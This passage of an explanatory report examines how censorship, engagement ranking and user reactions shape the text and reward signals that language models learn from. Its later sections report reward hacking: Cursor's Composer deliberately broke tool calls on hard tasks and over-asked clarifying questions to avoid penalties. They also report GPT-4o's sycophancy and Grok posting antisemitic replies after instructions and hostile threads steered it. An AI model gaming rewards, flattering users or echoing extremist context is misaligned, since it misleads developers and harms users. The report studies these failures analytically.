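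Collecting from many servers can recover text that only some of them block, but servers that use the same blocklist all lack the text it blocks. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) describes how administrators publish their blocklists and others adopt them.

### Never written

A message that someone decides not to write leaves no deleted post, error code or entry in a transparency database, so even the platform's own moderators can't count it. Researchers can ask people what they hold back, or compare what people write before and after it becomes riskier to write.

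*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users, and 90.4% said they censored themselves at least to some extent. Common motives were to avoid having posts deleted, losing an account or being summoned by the police. The fear of losing an account had some basis, since Weibo closed more than 300 of the roughly 3,500 accounts that Zhu and colleagues followed over about two months in 2012. The survey suggests that self-censorship is widespread, but it cannot show how many messages people leave unwritten or what those messages would have been about.

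After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, Twitter users there deleted and withheld text without Twitter having to remove anything. The law made loosely defined "seditious" and "secessionist" speech a crime. Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, compared Hong Kong's Twitter users with a random control group. The Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely to have deleted old tweets, and over a third more likely to have deleted their accounts or closed them to the public. They also wrote less and less about topics that chat apps in mainland China censor.

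The law probably didn't cause all of the decline. Mass protests filled the second half of 2019, and people would have written less about them afterwards anyway. A control group drawn from the whole world can't correct for that. But the count of sensitive tweets could also understate the decline, because it leaves out people who had deleted or closed their accounts before August 2022, and they may have been the most frightened.

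Rules that make writers identifiable might silence more of them. South Korea was the first country to enforce real names on certain websites, in 2007, and China has been moving towards a unique internet ID for every user, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025). Weibo took a milder step on 28 April 2022, when it announced that it would display every user's location, by province in China and by country abroad. It did so 16 minutes later, and users could not switch it off. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) found that the change did not deter criticism from users abroad but did worsen divisions between regions. A country reveals much less than a name, though, and critics abroad have less to fear from the police, so real-name rules could still have a strong effect on people inside China.

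Researchers who can see that a topic is missing may still be unable to tell why. Citizen Lab downloaded more than 36,000 public WeChat posts and found that certain sensitive keywords were very rare among both the deleted posts and the surviving ones. Its researchers suspected that WeChat was blocking such posts before publication, and users' reports supported this. But the data would look much the same if people had stopped writing them. The cause matters to a developer who moves a chatbot to a freer platform, because blocked messages would start arriving at once, while people who had learned to keep quiet might take years to speak up.

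Other people disguise sensitive words to get past keyword filters. Zhu and colleagues found that Weibo users inserted punctuation into the name of the city of Qidong and replaced characters in the names of politicians and dissidents. A chatbot trained on these posts would learn the disguised spellings better than the plain ones.

### When the rules change

Moderation changes, so a developer who measured its effects once would soon have to measure them again. In August 2016 Citizen Lab found that WeChat was blocking a combination of words about protests against a rumoured nuclear plant in the city of Lianyungang. By November WeChat no longer blocked the same words. A chatbot that learned from WeChat's group chats that year could have missed the protests while they were happening and then learned from people's later recollections of them.

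Policy changes are rarer but affect far more text. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and began waiting for someone to report them. Meta said it made the changes because it had been removing too much, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

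Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These percentages count only posts that break the rules, so they no longer include insults that the new rules allow. A system that learns from Facebook posts would still receive those insults like any other text.

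In 2026 Meta began shifting more of its moderation from human reviewers to AI systems, which it expected to catch more violations with fewer errors. This shift can alter the environment filter even if the rules stay the same, because AI systems and people make different mistakes. Someone who tracked only Meta's published rules would have no reason to expect the data to change.

Twitter's rules loosened after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and promised to protect free speech. Çetinkaya and Elmas note that it stopped labelling state-affiliated accounts such as Russia Today and no longer kept them out of its recommendations. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X Under Musk's Leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than in the months before, and stayed high until at least mid-2023. They couldn't tell which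 of the company's many changes was responsible.

X did not become more permissive in every respect. In March 2025 it withheld the account of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, who had 10 million followers, after Turkey's main opposition party announced him as its presidential candidate. A system that learned from X in Turkey could have received more hate speech than before 2022 but less text from the opposition.

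### Left out by law or by choice

European privacy law can remove a person's posts from training data whether they contain threats or harmless comments about football. In 2024 X began using public posts to train Grok by default, and users who objected had to find a setting to turn this off. Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees X in the EU, took the company to court that August. X then agreed not to train Grok on European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

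In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened. Meta argued that without these posts its models would understand European languages and culture less well. In May 2025, it began training on the public posts of adults who had not objected.

A regional ban removes more text in some languages than in others. If a platform loses its European posts, a model can still learn English and Spanish from the many people who write them elsewhere. But nearly everyone who writes in Danish or Hungarian lives in Europe, so the platform would lose most of its text in those languages. That includes local jokes, insults and political nicknames, many of which would first reach a chatbot released in Denmark through its users' messages.

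An individual opt-out removes everything a person has written in public from the training data, much as a suspension keeps out everything they would have written next. People who opt out probably care more about privacy than average, and may differ in their politics or their trust in technology companies. Researchers can't measure these differences from the remaining posts, which exclude everyone who opted out.

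Some exclusions apply only to certain learners. In June 2025 X changed its developer terms to forbid outsiders from training large AI models on its posts. *X ban using its content or API* (Vidonne, 2025) suggests that X wanted to keep the value of the posts for its own models. Grok can learn from posts that X's terms bar its competitors from training on.

In June 2025, Mastodon announced terms for its two servers that banned collecting users' data to train language models, but it withdrew the terms after users objected to other conditions, Connected Places reports. The ban would have had limited reach because posts travel between Mastodon servers, so a collector could have looked for copies on servers without such a rule.

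## Ranking and live search: text the learner gets too much of

A platform can leave a post online but show it to almost nobody, or it can show it to millions of people. Both decisions change the "how often shown" factor in the selection function.

The effect of ranking on a learner depends on how the learner's text is collected. A developer who copies every public post once gets one copy of each, whether the platform promoted or buried it. Ranking then affects the data only indirectly, because people reply to what they see and imitate what does well. Ranking affects the data much more directly if the developer samples posts in proportion to their views, if the developer keeps only posts with a minimum number of likes, or if the system reads search results from the top.

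With a minimum of that kind, users' votes help determine which posts enter the training data. Suppose people write 1,000 calm posts and 100 angry ones, so that 9% are angry, and a developer keeps only posts with more than 500 likes. If 2% of the calm posts and 3% of the angry ones get that many, the developer keeps 20 calm posts and 3 angry ones, and the angry share is 13%. If the platform then starts showing angry posts to more people, and 6% of them pass the minimum, the angry share rises to 23%, even though people are writing the same posts and the developer hasn't changed the rule.

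### Reddit votes as a test of quality

OpenAI used a popularity threshold to build WebText, the training set for its 2019 language model GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted pages that people had already picked out, but checking a copy of the whole web by hand would have been far too expensive. So they collected the pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma on Reddit, a discussion site where a post's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. They treated karma as a rough sign that readers had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

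The threshold was a developer filter, but Reddit's users, not OpenAI, decided which links reached 3 karma. Reddit's moderators could also remove a link before anyone voted on it. A page that appealed only to people who didn't use Reddit had almost no chance of getting into the dataset.

Developers of large web collections have since moved towards judging the text itself. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes the filters behind two such collections, both taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The RefinedWeb filter uses simple rules to remove pages that are not in English, repeat themselves too much or lack common words such as "the" and "with", among others. It kept 13% of the text in the paper's sample. The stricter DCLM-Baseline filter also removes duplicates and applies a trained quality classifier, and it kept 2.1%. A classifier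 does not use the number of people who liked a page to score it, but it could still favour popular styles of writing if its developer trained it on popular pages.

Popularity remains an easy rule to apply to social media, where the counts of likes and replies come attached to the text.

### What popular tweets did to four models

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a finished chat model trains further on short, popular posts. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental dulling that people blame on too much trivial online content.

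They started with a public collection of a million tweets from 2021 to 2023 and added up each tweet's likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" set contained tweets with more than 500 of these reactions and fewer than 30 tokens. Their control set contained tweets with no reactions and more than 100 tokens. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than a typical pretraining dataset.

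Xing and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Each model went through its set three times, learning to predict the next token. It then had a short round of instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) so that it would still respond to questions properly. They also trained models on mixtures of the two sets.

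The junk tweets lowered Llama 3 8B's scores the most. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answers after reasoning step by step, it got 72.1% right after training on the control tweets and 57.2% after the junk. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, it scored 89.7 after the control tweets and 71.0 after the junk. It also became more likely to follow harmful instructions.

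These headline comparisons can't isolate the effect of popularity, because the two sets also differed in length. The control set was also unusual, since only 1.3% of the collected tweets were longer than 100 tokens. Further runs on Llama 3 8B help separate the effects of popularity and length. For these, Xing and colleagues used tweets selected by length alone, tweets selected by popularity alone, random tweets, or ordinary web pages from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus.

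| What Llama 3 8B trained on | Science questions, % correct | Long-text score | Harmful-instruction risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets, instruction tuning only | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long tweets without reactions (the control set) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Tweets without reactions, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
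| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Short, popular tweets (the junk set) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The evidence that popular posts do harm is strongest for reasoning. Training on popular tweets of any length left the model 12.7 points worse at the science questions than training on random tweets, which did no more harm there than ordinary web pages. On long texts, random tweets were enough to cause most of the damage. Short tweets raised the risk score most, while popular tweets of any length left it lower than random ones did. A developer who dropped the most popular posts but kept the rest of Twitter might protect the model's reasoning but do little for its safety. However, the table gives one score per condition for one model, so small differences may be noise.

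Many of the wrong answers came from skipped reasoning. The model gave no reasoning on 75% of the science questions it failed after training on short, popular tweets, compared with 30% after training on short tweets of any popularity. The junk tweets were also angrier and more negative than the control tweets, but the experiment can't show whether the anger made any difference.

Scores also fell as the share of junk rose. When a fifth of the mixture was junk and the rest was control tweets, Llama 3 8B got 71.2% of the science questions right, less than a point below its score after training on control tweets alone. It got 69.3% with half junk and 64.1% with four fifths. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk and high-quality ones by their content, and agreed with human annotators 76% of the time. Llama scored 8.9 points lower on the science questions after training on only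 the junk tweets than after training on only the high-quality ones, but the gap disappeared when a fifth of the data was high-quality.

The other models' scores fell less. Compared with control tweets, the junk set lowered the science score by 4.5 points for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 3.9 for the 4-billion one and 6.7 for the smallest. On a personality questionnaire, Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the junk set, but training on the control tweets alone raised it to 39.7. None of the Qwen models scored above 12.2 after training on the junk set, and one fell from 21.5 before any tweets to 2.1.

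### Repairing the damage, and avoiding it

Xing and colleagues tried several repairs on the worst-affected version of Llama 3 8B. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made it skip reasoning less often but get more questions wrong. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. That repair requires a stronger model for every answer and doesn't change the weights.

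Retraining repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning tenfold, to 50,000 examples with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk set. The best repaired versions still scored 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Further training on clean web pages or on the control tweets helped less. These results don't prove that the damage is permanent, because the datasets used for retraining were small and general-purpose, and a company could retrain on far more data. A developer who kept a copy of the earlier weights could also go back to them.

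The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model's weights, made a large difference. At a tenth of the usual rate, the model scored 87.6 on long texts after the junk set and 91.9 after the control set. At ten times the usual rate, it scored 11.6 and 40.3, so even the long, unpopular tweets in the control set did severe damage. The drawback of the lower rate is that the model also learned less from the tweets. For a chatbot that trains on new posts every day, the learning rate may matter as much as the choice of posts.

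In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit where AI agents write nearly all the posts. Separately, they trained the model on an equally large sample from Reddit. Before training, the model correctly answered 36.6% of the questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After the heaviest training, it answered 18.7% correctly with Moltbook and 21.4% with Reddit. Since the score also fell with Reddit, the drop can't be attributed to machine-written text alone. The experiment doesn't test popularity, but like Xing and colleagues' random-tweet run, it shows that ordinary social media posts can harm a finished model when it trains on nothing else.

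Mohri and colleagues found that models trained from scratch tolerate bad text surprisingly well. They trained models on a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better with the unfiltered sample once they had trained long enough. Models of that size could even benefit from extra pages whose words had been randomly shuffled.

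The two results are compatible. A model that sees junk mixed with plenty of other text throughout its training can learn to tell the two apart. Xing and colleagues took models that had already finished training and then trained them on a block of tweets and little else. Mohri and colleagues also judged their models mainly by how well they predicted web pages and educational text, which is weak evidence of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. A chatbot that learns after release resembles the models in the brain rot experiment more closely if its developer trains it on each day's posts alone than if the developer mixes those posts with older and more varied text.

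### What engagement ranking favours on X

X's main feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will like, share, reply to or linger on them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American users. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

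The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by how much users said they valued them, the selected tweets were less angry and hostile, but they may have agreed more with what each user already believed. A developer who wants only "good" posts would therefore get different training data by selecting posts based on reactions than by asking people what they want to see.

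A larger experiment found that X's ranking also had a political tilt. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. The algorithm promoted conservative content, demoted posts by traditional news media and, according to Nature Asia's summary, showed more posts by political activists.

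Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it, because they kept following the accounts they had found through it. A chatbot that read only chronological posts from accounts its users followed would therefore still receive posts from some accounts that an earlier algorithm had promoted.

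Neither experiment measured what a machine would collect from X. Milli and colleagues looked at the top ten posts in the feeds of crowd workers who used Chrome on a computer. Gauthier and colleagues looked at the first 100 posts in each feed, but only for participants who agreed to install an extension (784 before the treatment and 599 after it). Posts further down may differ. Both studies covered only the United States, and the political tilt in particular might differ elsewhere.

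X has also replaced the system they tested, and it published the new system's code in January 2026. PPC Land reports that the new system drops all the hand-written signals and ranks posts with a model that predicts engagement from each user's history. That model is adapted from Grok-1, an early release of xAI's language model, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). Because the new system still ranks by predicted engagement, it may well go on favouring angry posts, but the 2023 figures can't show by how much.

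### Grok in July 2025

Grok can use posts on X without being trained on them. When users tag @grok in a public thread, it reads posts there before replying publicly. This arrangement went badly wrong in July 2025.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every request. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. Grok's account stopped posting that evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately.

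xAI explained itself that weekend in a statement that The Post Millennial quotes at length. The company traced the problem to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", in other words to software that handles a request before it reaches the language model. The update was live for 16 hours. It contained old code that xAI no longer meant to use, and this code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. xAI added that the fault was independent of the language model itself.

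Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one instruction in the old code told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language. ARY News quotes a third, "reply to the post just like a human". xAI said the instructions led Grok to give unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. The company removed the old code, reworked the system around it and wrote a new system prompt.

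Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had given a slightly different explanation before the statement came out, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The two explanations overlap on X because a user's request to @grok is itself a post, often a reply in a thread full of other people's posts.

### Instructions, live posts or training

Grok's instructions, the posts in its context and whatever it had learned from X during training could each have contributed to what it wrote. The public evidence separates what it learned in training from the other two in only one respect.

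If xAI is right that the language model was not at fault, training cannot explain why Grok's behaviour changed abruptly on 8 July and improved after the company removed the code. Training could still explain why the instructions had such an extreme result. Another model given the same prompt and thread might have made a crude joke or refused. A model trained on many X posts may have had more antisemitic material to draw on when told to reply like a human. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it gathers probably both played a part. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the test would require a version of Grok that had never trained on X.

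The effects of instructions and live posts are even harder to separate, because each probably depended on the other. A thread full of Nazi slogans does more harm to a chatbot told to match the thread's tone than to one told to ignore it, and the instruction to match tone does little harm in a thread about gardening. The timing doesn't separate the two effects either. The faulty update ran for only 16 hours, and the change to the published prompt came at least two days before the worst posts, so Grok seems to have received two new sets of instructions in quick succession, both encouraging it to be less polite.

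xAI could find out with a replay. It has the threads, the old and new instructions and the model. If the company ran the threads from 8 July with the earlier instructions, and then ran ordinary threads with the faulty ones, it would learn how much harm each caused alone and how much took both. Repeating the runs with a model that had seen little or no text from X would give some idea of what training contributed, although two models always differ in other ways as well.

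X's moderation probably gave Grok little protection in this episode, because Grok reads live posts. Ranking mattered less than one might expect, because users chose the threads by tagging Grok in them. Someone who wants the chatbot to misbehave can tag it in the most hostile thread on the platform, even if few people have seen that thread. But ranking may have made the problem worse after Grok answered, because its replies were public posts that could attract attention of their own, and anyone could tag it again underneath them.

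### Grok and X's data in late 2026

Grok still uses X in both ways. Its developer, now named SpaceXSI, advertises real-time search for the chatbot covered by its *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in October. In June 2026 Grok was still training on American users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), although European users' objections and regulators' demands have kept some posts out. X was then asking the US Federal Trade Commission to end a 2022 privacy order, which it said was hindering its AI work.

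The company has meanwhile been looking for text elsewhere. In August Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, that Grok would train on their work (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). In September SpaceX discussed buying the customer records of failed startups, according to Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026). Adding engineering documents and business records would make X posts a smaller share of Grok's training data. The mixtures in the brain rot experiment suggest that this could reduce any harm popular posts do to Grok's reasoning. It would not change what Grok finds when it searches X or reads a thread.

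Outsiders may soon learn a little more about the training data from a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of it. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to stop the state from enforcing the law against the company while their dispute continues, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a summary may name a source and the period of collection, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A summary could therefore confirm that Grok trained on X posts from a given year without showing whether xAI had copied every post once or favoured the ones with the most likes.

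## User reactions as a training signal, and the reactions that go missing

A chatbot learns from users' reactions as well as their words. A developer can turn a click, a kept edit or a thank-you into a reward signal, a number that training is meant to increase. If some reactions never reach the developer, the number is wrong, and the chatbot learns from the error.

### From a keystroke to a new version

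Programmers who use the code editor Cursor see suggested edits as they type. They press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignore it and type something else. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

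0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that tries to maximise this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of success.

The model varies its suggestions at random, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely and the others less likely. The method needs reactions to the current version because the model has changed since older ones. When Jackson and his co-authors wrote, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and ignored far fewer.

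Developers also have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for another coding tool, which records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone then gives the same negative signal as one who dislikes the suggestion.

Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Software on the user's computer records how they respond to Composer's work. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses the rewards to update the model's weights. It then tests the new version to make sure nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, and the next one starts with reactions to the new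 version.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which some users got one version and others got another. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but a company that ships several versions a day can accumulate them quickly. The first two measures are user reactions, so they have some of the same gaps as the reward. A programmer annoyed enough to stop using Composer sends no more dissatisfied messages, so losing that programmer makes the figures look better. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which is built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

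### How Composer learned to break its own tools

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, some of which are invalid. Cursor at first left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an attempt with an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

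Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of its tasks, and each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Its average reward is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. If all the failures drop out of the data, the average rises to +1, although the model solves no more tasks than before. If only a third of the failures drop out, 40 successes and 40 failures remain from every 100 attempts, so the average is 0 even though the model fails most of the time.

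The same arithmetic explains why Composer broke its calls only on hard tasks. A discarded attempt doesn't change the weights, so it is worth zero. A genuine attempt is worth −0.2 on average if the chance of success is 40%, which makes discarding it better, but +0.4 if the chance is 70%. Once a broken call counts as −1, breaking it is never the better choice.

Composer also learned a less obvious way to avoid bad scores: putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and without a change it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

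Both problems arose from rules that Cursor had written and could rewrite. A platform's moderation could produce the first problem too, and the chatbot's developer would have no rule to fix. Suppose a chatbot in a group chat answers 100 questions with sarcastic jokes. Forty people send a laughing emoji and sixty send an insult, but the platform blocks the insults. If a laugh counts as +1 and an insult as −1, the developer sees an average of +1 instead of −0.2. The other 60 jokes seem to have received no reaction, and the developer might assume that those people had nothing to add. Training would then make the chatbot more sarcastic. The insults are missing because of their content, and the chatbot's own behaviour affects how many go missing.

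### Customers who say thank you for nothing

A polite user can hide a chatbot's failure as effectively as a blocked message can. Kongsilp's simulations of nightly training show how much this can matter. They covered 127 "lives" of small language models, most of them in a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a customer asked for.

Kongsilp compared five judges, each with its own way of choosing the attempts to train on. The scores below are averages out of 100 after two weeks. A model that never trained scored 14.2.

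| Judge | What the judge goes by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| Customer's stated verdict | The customer's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the customer's words | 23.1 |
| A separate "feedback sense" | The request and the customer's reaction, but not the purchase | 39.7 |

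The figure for the feedback sense comes from a separate run with the same kind of customer, in which the true-outcome judge scored 62.0. Individual lives also differed widely from the averages. With the stated verdict, for instance, three of the five lives ended at 54 to 61, while two stayed at 14 to 19.

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. Kongsilp ran five of them for a simulated year, and they fell from a peak of 52 to an average of 5. One model that learned from true outcomes for a year ended at 61. These results aren't perfectly comparable, because models got a second try at failed tasks under the other judges but not under the true-outcome judge.

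Kongsilp points out that the correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures in a model's lessons and its final score is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night provides better evidence, because every life starts from about the same level. Of 20 lives that used a feedback sense, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

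Most of these bad lessons came from polite customers. One customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the feedback sense gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the model trained on the failed attempt that night.

The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0% of resigned goodbyes and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. But it also accepted fewer sincere approvals, and the models that relied on it got only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as with the true-outcome judge. Four of the five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why their scores fell.

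In a customer-service test, user reactions were misleading even when interpreted correctly, because the simulated customers couldn't see the database where the agent was supposed to change their flights and orders. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it hadn't done so. The feedback sense correctly classified such thanks as sincere, yet 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%. Mistaken thanks probably explain only part of this decline, because the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on verified successes. Those successes came mostly from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other tasks.

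Politeness can distort a reward more than silence does. Suppose again that 60 of 100 attempts fail. If 40 of the disappointed customers say nothing and the developer ignores silent cases, 40 successes and 20 failures remain, for an average of +0.33. If those 40 customers say "thank you" instead, the developer counts 80 successes and 20 failures, for an average of +0.6.

Rules against rudeness could add to the problem, because removing angry complaints leaves the polite ones, which are harder to recognise as complaints. Kongsilp used a much larger language model to label training examples for the feedback sense, and it labelled half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself. But all the customers were simulated, and real ones may be blunter.

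### Thumbs-up for flattery

OpenAI had trouble with user ratings on a far larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believes went wrong.

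OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how user ratings can teach a model to flatter. Suppose the main training signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings make up half the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.70. If they make up 60%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72. This modest change in the weights reverses which answer the model learns to prefer, even though nobody intended to reward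 flattery.

Ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing flaws in those ratings. OpenAI could see the problem by the Sunday after the release, changed the model's instructions that night, and began restoring the previous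 version on Monday, 28 April.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People rate an answer when they read it. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may regret it months later, but is unlikely to scroll back and change the rating.

Short-term reactions can still carry useful information about the long term. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model to predict when users would give a reply a "Love" reaction, a rare response that correlates with users staying longer on the service. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. The paper advises against training for Love reactions alone, because they mainly capture a positive tone, and recommends separate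 checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

After the rollback, OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can catch problems that staff miss, though people who sign up to test a chatbot may react differently from other users.

### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

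Meta studied hostile users in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot on a website open to any adult in the United States who accepted the terms. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for disliking it. They could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Shuster, Xu and colleagues explain in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that the chatbot didn't learn live. Meta would collect conversations and train later versions on them in large batches, which gave it time to filter out bad data.

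Early users liked 4% of the largest model's replies and disliked about 3%. Meta asked paid crowdworkers to check a sample of users' ratings of a smaller version, and the crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The test was strict for likes, because an objection from any one of three crowdworkers counted as disagreement. The crowdworkers also judged 31% of users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

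In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users and ignore trolls. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half of the labels came from helpers, who labelled correctly, and half came from trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

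To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with users' labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part. They treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction, and a user as suspicious if many of their labels did. The best method in the main test removed everything from the most suspicious users, then individual suspicious labels from everyone else.

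The table shows how often the final model made mistakes. The last column is for "gaslight" trolls, who wrote only hard-to-recognise toxic messages and labelled them all safe.

| What the researchers removed | Errors, helpers only | Errors, half ordinary trolls | Errors, half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
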